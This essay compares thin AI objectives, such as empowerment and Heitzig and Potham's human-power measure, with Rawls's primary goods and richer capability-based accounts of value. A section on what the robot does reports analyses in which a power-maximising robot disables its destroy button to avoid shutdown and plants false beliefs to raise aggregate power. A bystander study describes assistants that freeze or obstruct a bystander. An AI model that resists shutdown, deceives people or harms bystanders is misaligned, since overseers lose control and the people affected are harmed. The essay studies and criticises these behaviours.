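Rawls assumed that the parties in the original position want things that are useful whatever their aims turn out to be. Some AI researchers similarly want machines to increase what people are able to do without learning what they want to do. For example, a care-home robot could clear a blocked corridor so that residents can reach more rooms, whichever rooms they prefer. Designers can add this thin objective to boundary constraints as a positive goal.

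The usual alternative is a system that infers a person's goals from her behaviour and pursues them. But the same behaviour often fits several goals, and goals change. A resident who walks towards the kitchen may want tea, company or the garden door beyond it. A robot that guesses wrong may get in her way, while clearing the corridor helps her in all three cases.

### Counting the states a person can reach

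The best-known measure of what someone can do is empowerment:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state of the world, A is the person's action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability that she takes each action. I is the mutual information between the action and the later state, which is how much we learn about that state, on average, by learning the action. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Engineers call the maximum the channel capacity, and they use the same formula to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry.

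*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the mutual information into two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first entropy is high if many different states may follow, and the second is high if the resulting state remains uncertain even when we know the action.

Suppose a lift has four buttons and each takes a resident to a different floor. Once we know which button she presses, we know where she will end up, so the second entropy is zero. The first is greatest if she presses each button with probability 1/4:

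E = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

When each action has one predictable result, a person's empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. If she is in a lift with four buttons, each for a different floor, her empowerment is 2 bits. With eight floors it would be 3 bits. A fifth button for a floor the lift already serves would add nothing. If the lift went to one of the four floors at random whatever she pressed, she could still arrive at any of them, but her empowerment would be zero, because the entropy of her destination would be 2 bits both before and after she chose a button.

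Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the empowerment measure in 2005, defining it in terms of a sequence of actions and the resulting state. Researchers first applied it to an agent's control over its own surroundings. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani suggested replacing the "three laws of robotics" with the aim of protecting and increasing human empowerment. Empowerment is hard to compute except in small environments, so in 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues instead measured the variety of states that someone reaches by acting at random. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate "effective empowerment", which is based on how the person actually behaves rather than on the maximum over possible behaviour.

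It matters whose actions go into the empowerment formula, because an assistant that increased its own empowerment could leave its user with less control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the formula to a language model's own actions, as a sign of how capable the model is.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI assistant and then have to fix the part that doesn't match what they intended. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They reason that a programmer has low empowerment while typing routine code, because what she types is predictable. If the assistant writes that code for her, her next action has more effect on the program.

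Their method, Empower, needs only programs that people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely each following piece of text is. It then selects the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that much:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, π̂ is the probability the model assigns to them, and η is a number the designer chooses. If η is 1, the threshold probability is 1/2. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.31, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

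In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong rival. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues then used a language model to simulate the programmer on difficult coding problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the new assistant than with one that had only learned to imitate human code.

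These are good results for a method that doesn't infer what the programmer is trying to build. But 18 people is a small sample, and instead of computing empowerment, the method relies on an argument that, under certain assumptions, a text's predictability gives an approximate upper limit on empowerment. The participants may have liked the assistant mainly because it interrupted them less and stopped before it made mistakes.

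### Influence over things nobody wants

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences that matter to nobody. Suppose an assistant can give a resident one of two remote controls. One switches ten coloured lights on and off, so she can produce 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. The other opens whichever of four doors she wants to go through, which is 2 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment will give her the remote for the lights, because it offers more bits.

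Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap can be as large as one likes. They also study what an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, which they call goal revelation. For a person with several possible goals, they show:

a minimum that rises with her ability to attain her goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

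Being able to reliably attain any of many goals therefore requires a lot of empowerment, but someone with a lot of empowerment may attain none of them. If an electrician rewires the lift so that each button reliably takes people to a wrong floor, the resident's empowerment is still 2 bits. An observer who knew the wiring could even work out which floor she wanted, but she never gets there if she keeps pressing the button for that floor.

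In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated, but the same state scored highest on all three only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee the others, though they don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective on its own.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) had already proposed a measure based on attainment. A successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a revised version from axioms and cites Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. In both papers, a robot has a model of how the world works, a list of goals that each person might have, and a model of how she would act if she had each goal. The robot doesn't try to find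 out which goal she really has.

A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which she is on the third floor. In the 2025 version, the list must be wide enough for every possible course of events to fulfil at least one goal. In the 2026 version, every state must belong to at least one goal. For each goal g, the robot estimates her capability C(g), the probability that she would attain it if she tried, reduced by a factor γ_h for each step it takes. Her individual power is then:

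I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. If she can attain any of four goals for certain and without delay, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives reliable abilities more weight. With ζ = 2, two certain options give 1 bit, but four options that each work half the time give 0 bits, since 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

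The next table compares the measures for four lifts. The possible goals are the four floors, ζ is 2, delay doesn't matter, and the resident always presses the button for the floor she wants.

| Lift | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every button works | 2 | 2 |
| Each button works 70% of the time, otherwise a random other floor | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Random floor, whatever she presses | 0 | −2 |
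| Every button reliably leads to a wrong floor | 2 | −∞ |

Individual power ranks the wrongly wired lift last, which seems right. In the 2026 version, individual power can't fall below zero, because a person's current state always counts as one attained goal.

The formula follows from the axioms, which require, for example, that adding a goal she cannot reach doesn't change her power, and that her powers over two unrelated parts of the world add up. But the axioms don't determine the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. A list with forty dinners and one entry for visiting a sister would make the kitchen look more important than the bus stop she needs for the visit. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which removes the separate list but still leaves the designer to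 decide how finely the model divides the world into states.

### People who make mistakes

Channel capacity assumes people use their options perfectly. In the 2025 version, the robot expects a person to act from habit sometimes. Otherwise, she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β_h determines how reliably. She has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, which may reflect social norms. She also expects the robot to do the worst thing its commitments still allow.

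Heitzig and Potham include that last assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not because they think it is realistic. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, and a resident wants either tea or her newspaper. She can't tell which button to press, so in the model she chooses at random and gets what she wants half the time. If the robot commits to bringing tea for one button and the newspaper for the other, she can get whichever she wants. The robot therefore has reason to label the buttons and bring what she selects, without having to guess what she wants.

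The 2026 version accepts any model of how people behave given their goals, and moves a model like the earlier one to an appendix. The results depend on how accurate this model is. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate one, which would make the robot overestimate people's power.

### Adding up people and years

A robot that serves many people has to combine their individual powers. The 2026 version does this in two steps. Present aggregate power at a time t is:

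P_t = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over all the people. Long-term power is:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P_t))^ρ

That sum covers the present (t = 0) and all later times. The robot then favours actions that lead to a higher L.

The parameter ξ (xi) protects people who have little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, enough to choose between two goals. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, no increase in the other's power can compensate. Under the 2026 paper's general rule, the gains of k others, who also start with 1 bit each, cannot compensate for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the rule protects a person against only one other. If there are two others and each goes from two options to more than four, the aggregate rises despite the first person's loss. A larger ξ protects her against more people, and as ξ grows without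 limit, the ranking comes to depend on whoever has least, much as in Rawls's difference principle.

People who already have many options get less protection. When ξ is 1 and a person has a large number k of options, taking one away can be offset by giving two more to someone else who also has k, or five more to someone who has 2k.

These are the choices that a designer has to make, with the values from the 2025 simulation where it specifies them:

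| Choice | What it controls | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Set of possible goals | Which outcomes count as things a person might want | Every open square |
| Human model | Habits, skill and expectations of others | Learned in simulation |
| γ_h | How much delay reduces a person's capability | 0.99 |
| ζ | How much reliable options count over uncertain ones | 2 |
| ξ | How strongly the least powerful are protected | 1 |
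| η | How strongly the robot avoids uneven power over time | 1.1 |
| γ_r | How much later power counts | 0.99 |
| ρ | How strongly the robot avoids uncertainty about future power | Not yet included |
| β_r | How strictly the robot picks the highest-scoring action | 5 |

Some of these choices are value judgements as well as technical settings. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might sacrifice those aspects for a slightly higher score.

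### What the robot does

In the 2025 simulation, a robot and a human moved around a small grid. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the human would behave for each goal, and then which of its own actions increased her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

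This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without information about the human's goal. The case is also easy, because opening the door helps her with many goals and harms nobody. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, so most of the other predictions come from mathematical analysis of simple situations.

One concerns menus. An empowerment maximiser offers as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes with a long menu. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is about:

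k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For a person with β_h = 2 and a robot with ζ = 2, this is about 6. Lengthening the menu from 6 options to 20 lowers her chance of picking the one she wants from 60 per cent to 28 per cent, and her power from about 1.1 bits to 0.65.

The robot may also ask for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and γ_h is 0.99. By the 2025 paper's calculation, the robot should ask for confirmation twice. The 2026 paper's calculation also includes the delay during the final, successful round of questions, which reduces the number to one. The robot starts again if her answers are inconsistent, so with one confirmation she gets what she wanted almost 99 per cent of the time.

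A less reassuring prediction is that the robot will sometimes prevent a human from switching it off. A robot that can disable its pause button or its destroy button usually keeps the pause button working, because being able to pause it is itself a power for the human. But it usually disables the destroy button, because it could no longer help her if she used it. In a 2026 calculation, the human's power is 100 while the robot works and 90 while it doesn't. If there is also more than a negligible chance that she will use the destroy button, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. The robot's reason to prevent her from switching it off gets stronger as she depends on it more.

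A robot that maximizes aggregate human power may also deceive people. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 75 per cent chance of attaining her goal. But each does better by defecting if she expects the other to cooperate, so when their beliefs are correct, one defects and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and has a one in three chance. If the robot makes each falsely believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and aggregate power is higher.

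Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, given that they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. This seems too generous to the measure, because a person whose robot has disabled its off switch has lost control over something important. A formula that counts this as a gain has probably left something out. They also propose remedies, such as penalizing the robot for creating false beliefs and having it assume that it may break down, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

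### People the assistant does not serve

Most work on empowerment considers one assistant and one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The simulation takes place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and when either reaches theirs, a new one appears elsewhere.

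They trained assistants with two objectives. One increased the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it. Afterwards they calculated:

bystander's loss = her empowerment with a randomly acting assistant − her empowerment with the trained assistant

They added up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, and a positive result meant that the trained assistant had disempowered her. They tested 100 layouts in each of four conditions, which differed in what the assistant could do. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

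| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant did worse in every row, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the 96 per cent. The goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and learned to freeze her whenever she moved near the user. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop her.

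The thin objective therefore did better here than one that tried to learn what the user wanted. It still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because moving it never benefited the user.

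These rates don't show how often real assistants would harm bystanders. They measure whether the bystander lost power, not how much. They also compare the trained assistant with one that moves at random, which may sometimes free people by accident. But they do show that the harm can occur without malice or an unusual layout.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her goals significantly less often. The aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose would also count the bystander, and would give her more weight if she had less power, but it would still allow the robot to trade her losses against other people's gains.

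### Combining the objective with boundary constraints

A boundary constraint can rule out such trades. Let B(s) be the set of actions that the rules allow in state s. A simple version includes an action only if, for every person, the probability that it intrudes on her body, property or decisions without her consent is at most ε. The robot scores the permitted actions by the long-term power Q that it expects to follow:

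probability of action a ∝ 2^(β_r × Q(s, a)) if a is in B(s), and 0 otherwise

This is the rule from the 2026 paper with the constraint added. In a hypothetical example, the care-home robot has three options, β_r is 5, and the scores already include everyone's power.

| Action | Score Q | Intrudes on someone? | Probability without constraint | Probability with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | No | 0.1% | 3% |
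| Clear the corridor | 2 | No | 3% | 97% |
| Take a neighbour's wheelchair without asking | 3 | Yes | 97% | 0% |

Without the constraint, the robot almost always takes the wheelchair, because the gain to others outweighs the neighbour's loss. With only the constraint and no objective, it could wait all day. With both, it usually clears the corridor.

When the robot calculates Q, it must apply the constraint to later actions too. Otherwise it might move towards the wheelchair for a benefit it will never be allowed to obtain. If it plans correctly, it may find that asking the neighbour is worthwhile, since his consent would make taking the wheelchair permissible.

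Such rules would fit into the 2025 framework. The robot's commitments already reduce the actions it may choose from, and a designer could remove intrusive actions in the same way. This would also make it easier for people to plan, because the model assumes they expect the worst that the robot is still free to do. With a finite β_r, every available action has some chance of being chosen, and Heitzig and Potham note that their robot would, with some small probability, operate a switch that destroys the world. A strict prohibition would reduce the probability of any forbidden action to zero.

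Someone still has to draw the boundaries. If ε is zero, the robot may be unable to move a box, because almost any movement carries some risk of hitting somebody. A rule against intrusion also wouldn't have freed the bystander in the corner, because if the assistant wronged her, it did so by doing nothing. Only an objective that gives some weight to her options would have freed her. But a designer could deal with the pause button and the false beliefs by simply forbidding the robot to disable its off switch or deceive people.

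Heitzig and Potham also describe the reverse arrangement, in which human power is the constraint and the robot pursues some other objective, such as helping its current user. With ρ = 1, an action is permissible if:

expected value of −2^(−L) after the action ≥ −2^(−η × P) / (1 − γ_r)

The right-hand side is the value of a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level P forever. The robot may therefore do what its user wants as long as it doesn't expect to leave humanity with less power in the long run. They warn that some constraints of this general kind might be impossible to satisfy, for instance if every available action reduces human power. The robot must also learn what its user wants, which their own objective was designed to avoid.

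## AI proposals that use richer accounts of value

A robot that only widens people's options does not need an account of which options are worth having. Other researchers doubt that an AI system can help people reliably without one, so they have proposed fuller accounts of what is valuable. Each proposal needs someone to supply the account and a way to proceed when people disagree with it.

### Why preferences are not enough

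Developers often train AI systems on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the system to produce answers that the program rates highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. A woman who visits her mother every Sunday may do it out of love, out of duty or to avoid a quarrel. An assistant given only her preference for visiting over staying at home can't predict whether she would welcome a video call instead.

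Some AI proposals treat preference as a "thin" concept and would have AI systems work with "thick" ones, such as honesty, beauty and health. This use of the words comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Coward" is thick because it describes how a man behaves in danger and also criticises him, whereas "bad" is thin because it only criticises him. Some writers on AI also draw on "thick description", a phrase the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for accounts of behaviour that include what it means to the people involved. Rawls used "thin" in a different sense from both, to contrast thin theories of the good with full ones.

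Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a human decision in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her.
2. She weighs the values against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked.
3. She chooses, using whatever ranking she has.

For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. She can say which option is better for freedom and which for security, but may be unable to say which is better overall. With a single utility score, one option must rank above the other or the two must be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score may be adequate for narrower choices, such as buying groceries, where people can usually weigh quality against cost.

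Preferences also change, sometimes because of addiction or oppression, and we can't tell from preferences alone which changes an assistant should respect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers align each system with standards for its role. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, by admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm others on the user's behalf. They point out that developers already do something like this when they ask people which answer is more helpful or truthful, because those people apply a standard rather than report what they want for themselves.

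This describes current practice well, but it leaves open what the standard should require. A user who wants blunt advice and one who wants encouragement have different ideas of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the standard's content to negotiation among everyone with a stake in the system. Their paper is a critical review and research agenda, so it draws its evidence from known failures of preference models and does not test an alternative.

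### A formal test of assistance

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) try to define when an AI system benefits someone. They start from Sen's capability set Q, the set of lives open to a person, and judge each life b in two ways. The function r(b) measures how far that life gives her Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, and θ is the minimum she is entitled to in each. The function v(b) measures how well that life serves each of her own goals, as she sees them after informed reflection, and keeps a separate score for each goal instead of adding them up.

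An interaction with an AI system changes the set from Q to Q′. London and Heidari state two conditions that it must meet to be morally permissible:

(1) If Q contained at least one life with r(b) ≥ θ, then Q′ must contain one too.

(2) For every life b in Q that no other life in Q beats, Q′ must contain a life b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

One life is better for a person than another if it is at least as good for all of her goals and better for at least one. Condition (1) protects a minimum that everyone shares, and condition (2) protects the best lives open to her. The interaction counts as assistance if it improves her basic capabilities, or if it meets condition (2) and gives her something strictly better than one of those best lives.

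One of their cases involves an older adult whose family installs a monitoring system in her home. Suppose she is called Vera and has two goals, privacy and safety. The scores below are invented.

| Life | Privacy | Safety | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home without a device | 9 | 5 | Before, and with the alarm |
| At her son's house | 3 | 8 | Always |
| At home with a camera she can't turn off | 5 | 10 | Only if her son installs the camera |
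| At home with an alarm she can turn off | 9 | 7 | Only if she gets the alarm |

At first, neither of Vera's two possible lives is better than the other. If her son installs the camera, no life open to her offers privacy of at least 9 and safety of at least 5, so the camera fails condition (2), even if it keeps her above all ten minimums and so meets condition (1). If her son added the scores, he would think the camera had improved her life from 14 to 15. The alarm meets condition (2) because both of her earlier lives remain open, and it counts as assistance because living at home with it is better than living there without it.

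London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only lets someone do something new that she likes, such as playing music by voice command. The remote control for ten coloured lights, which scored well on empowerment, would probably be a weak benefit at most.

Vera's son might reply that he knows better. London and Heidari allow paternalism when four conditions hold: the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed, she is missing a relevant fact, there is no way to tell her in time, and the remedy does not burden her more than the risk justifies. A man who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train can meet all four. Vera's son does not, because she knows that she might fall and he could simply talk to her. London and Heidari distinguish this wrong from four others:

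| Wrong | What the other party does | How it might happen to Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her for her own good without meeting the four conditions | Her son installs the camera because he cares more about her safety than her privacy |
| Coercion | Uses force or threats | He says he will stop doing her shopping unless she accepts it |
| Deception | Controls what she knows | He hides how much it records |
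| Exploitation | Steers her choice for someone else's material gain | The seller gets her to share recordings that it can sell |
| Domination | Has enough power to get her to do what he wants, whatever her own goals are | He controls her money and visitors so that she lives as he likes |

They treat domination as the broadest of these, since in every row she ends up serving someone else's idea of what she should do.

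Most of the content here comes from Vera, and the rest comes from Nussbaum's list. People who disagree about the good life can each have their own v. But condition (2) seems too strict when people compete. Suppose two applicants most want the same job. Whichever one a hiring system selects, the other loses one of her best possible lives, so the system can't permissibly fill the post. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model does not determine whose interests should come first. They offer the test as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say they do not currently intend anyone to automate it. They report no trial of whether it leads to better products.

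### An audit based on Nussbaum's list

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the same list to check systems during development, beyond what the law requires. They ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from a system, and how its design accounts for them. In 2019, for example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a widely used health algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The algorithm judged illness by past spending on health care, which works only for people who could get care.

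Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select patients from their health records. The audit has four steps. The developers first document how they built the system. Software then searches the document for passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then meet the developers to discuss design changes.

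The auditors might notice that the developers assumed every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which excludes people in insecure housing. They might also find that the developers left out scanned records because these are harder for software to read. If such records come mainly from poorer areas, the system will learn little about the patients there. A test result may also be missing because the patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored her doctor's advice or tested herself at home.

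Ratti and Graves take their list of capabilities from Nussbaum and let the auditors decide which conversion factors matter. Disagreements go to the final meeting, but Ratti and Graves give no rule for what happens if the developers reject the auditors' advice. They say that no capability may be removed from the list or traded for another, yet for simplicity they audit only health. A programme that improved patients' diets could therefore pass the audit even if it ended the meals they shared with their families.

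The questions are specific enough for a developer to answer, which makes them more useful than an instruction to respect autonomy. But the meal company is imaginary, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health algorithm without capability theory, so neither example shows that this audit finds more problems than other methods.

### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, with what people value. It argues that values become distorted as they pass between these levels. A person wants meaningful connection, but a social media platform measures daily users, its advertisers count views and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Writing values down in ordinary language does not solve the problem. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant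 told to "be helpful" could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or a norm. The restrictions are of four kinds:

- The first concerns subject or form. For example, a value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else.
- The second requires a link to practice, such as a community's actual acceptance of a norm.
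- The third is a basic test of fitness, such as whether a consideration remains beneficial from many points of view or whether people could justify it to each other.
- The fourth requires an improvement on an earlier value. When honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the listener may explain which should come first.

Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. They conclude that their project "does not impose any singular vision of human flourishing".

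Their main working example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman published in 2024. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and the method records these considerations as values. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgments link the values in a network called a "moral graph", and an algorithm identifies the values the group considers wisest.

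The comparison with grammar is less reassuring than it sounds, because these rules decide which of a person's convictions count as values. Edelman and colleagues would exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means. That is reasonable for most people, but someone might see building a great fortune as an achievement in itself.

The abortion case raises a more serious difficulty. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they focused on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Many believers would agree that this is what they meant. But believers who think scripture settles the question would say the interview had replaced their conviction with a milder one.

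The claim is true in the sense that a monk and a violinist can both enter their values in the graph, and the rules rank neither life above the other. But the rules favour people who treat their values as open to reflection and revision, much as Rawls's second moral power does. Edelman and colleagues argue that nobody can elicit preferences without assumptions about what is worth caring about, and that researchers should acknowledge these assumptions. By that argument, their own grammar also rests on such assumptions, and they should acknowledge them.

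The restrictions would matter more if institutions used them to distribute money. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an organisation could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much it helps them flourish by their own values. The company would then have no financial reason to serve a conviction that the method had filtered out.

In the 2024 study, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but the survey measured approval of the procedure, not whether an assistant that used the graph would give better advice. The three researchers who designed the method are also lead authors on *Full-Stack Alignment*. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical.

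### Principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that researchers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He considered three ways to find such principles: an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights; a choice behind a veil of ignorance; and democratic methods for combining people's views.

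On this approach the public supplies the content, and an AI system needs no complete account of anyone's good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice, so they prefer standards for particular roles. They seem right that narrower standards are easier to agree on. People who disagree about religion may still agree on how an assistant should help with a tax return. But such standards help less with a general assistant, because the Christian girl may ask it about abortion.

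Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the second method in 2023. In five studies with about 2,500 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to tell the assistant to prioritise the worst-off, and more likely to keep their choice after learning their position. This is more direct evidence than most of the other proposals have, but it only concerns how an assistant should divide its help and leaves open what counts as helping. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes.

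The two lines of work have since converged. Gabriel is a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, and he and Zhi-Xuan also helped write a 2025 paper on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could justify to each other. Edelman and colleagues suggest that when a written rule fits a case badly, an AI system could simulate what people would agree to. For example, an AI moderator might let members of a minority use a slur they have reclaimed, despite a ban on slurs. The system could do this quickly and in cases nobody foresaw. But Dworkin's objection to Rawls, that hypothetical agreements bind nobody, applies here too, and the people whose agreement the system simulates may never find out what it assumed they would accept.

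## What the Rawls debate predicts for thin AI objectives

A thin objective spares designers much of the work that a fuller account of value requires, and Rawls favored primary goods for a similar reason. If the objections to primary goods also apply to thin AI objectives, we should be able to use them to predict where such objectives will go wrong, and we can compare those predictions with published results.

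Heitzig and Potham want AI researchers to debate whether AI systems should pursue rewards or human power, much as traditional welfare theorists and defenders of capabilities have debated each other. But they cite Sen and Nussbaum, not Rawls, so most of the following parallels between the Rawls debate and the AI debate are inferences rather than published findings.

| Choice in the AI objective | Counterpart in Rawls | Prediction |
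|---|---|---|
| How to describe states | Which goods are on the list | A new description can reverse which of two lives scores higher |
| Which goals to include | The claim that everyone wants more | The system will resist people who want fewer options |
| How to weight goals | The index | Equal weights will suit some people's plans better than others |
| How to combine people | Individual shares and the difference principle | Goods that people can only have together will be easy to miss |
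| Whose options count | Who counts as a citizen | Those outside the count will lose options |

### A city life and a village life

Suppose a robot can help a woman move to a city or to a village. In the city she could spend her time in any of eight places, and she has one existing tie, to a sister who lives there. The village has only two places to go, but any of eight neighbours might become her close friend. Assume she can achieve each of these goals with certainty and without delay, so her power in bits is again the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

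| What the designer counts | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Places | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Ties | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| Places and ties together | log₂ (8 × 1) = 3 bits | log₂ (2 × 8) = 4 bits |

Each life is the same in every row, but a robot will choose the city for her if it counts places and the village if it counts ties.

Counting both seems fairer, and it favours the village. But if the designer divides each of the city's eight places into three, such as a district into its flats, shops and park, the city has 24 goals and about 4.6 bits, which puts it ahead. If the designer also divides the village's two places into three each, the village has 48 goals and about 5.6 bits, and it leads again.

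Making every possible state a goal, as the 2026 paper suggests, may not solve this. Heitzig and Potham considered a similar choice in their 2025 paper and thought it too specific for complex settings. They added that such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements", meaning changes that divide states more finely. The city and the village are an example of this problem.

The way they would build the list is also likely to divide goals unevenly. They hope to derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about the world and about what people generally want. If the training text describes careers and restaurants in more detail than the ties between neighbours, the robot's list will contain more goals for life in the city. This would be a new form of Nagel's objection, since nobody would have intended to favour individualists. Researchers could test for this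 by having a language model list the goals available in each life, computing both scores, and then merging near-duplicate goals to see whether the order changes.

The example may even overstate the village's score, because it treats the eight ties as things the woman can choose between. Kis's communalists are born into their ties. Suppose she already has all eight and can't give any of them up. If the designer lists each tie as a separate goal, she has attained eight goals and scores 3 bits. But a designer who thinks only of choices could define each goal as a complete pattern of ties. She would then have attained one pattern, with no other in reach, and would score 0 despite all her friends.

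### A vow

The woman moves to the city, and some years later she wants to enter a convent there under a vow never to leave. If the convent is one of the eight places, taking the vow will lower her score for places from 3 bits to 0.

Rawls replied that people who don't want more of the primary goods don't have to accept them. He could let a woman vow to give some of them up and not punish her if she broke the vow, so she would keep her legal liberties. A robot that maximises her power has a reason to make sure she can break the vow in practice as well as in law, but a vow she can easily undo may not be the one she wanted.

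Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to delay an irreversible choice but eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal behind that choice. The formal result supporting this expectation assumes a robot that gives no weight to later power. Their formula gives a different answer for a patient robot, which does give weight to later power.

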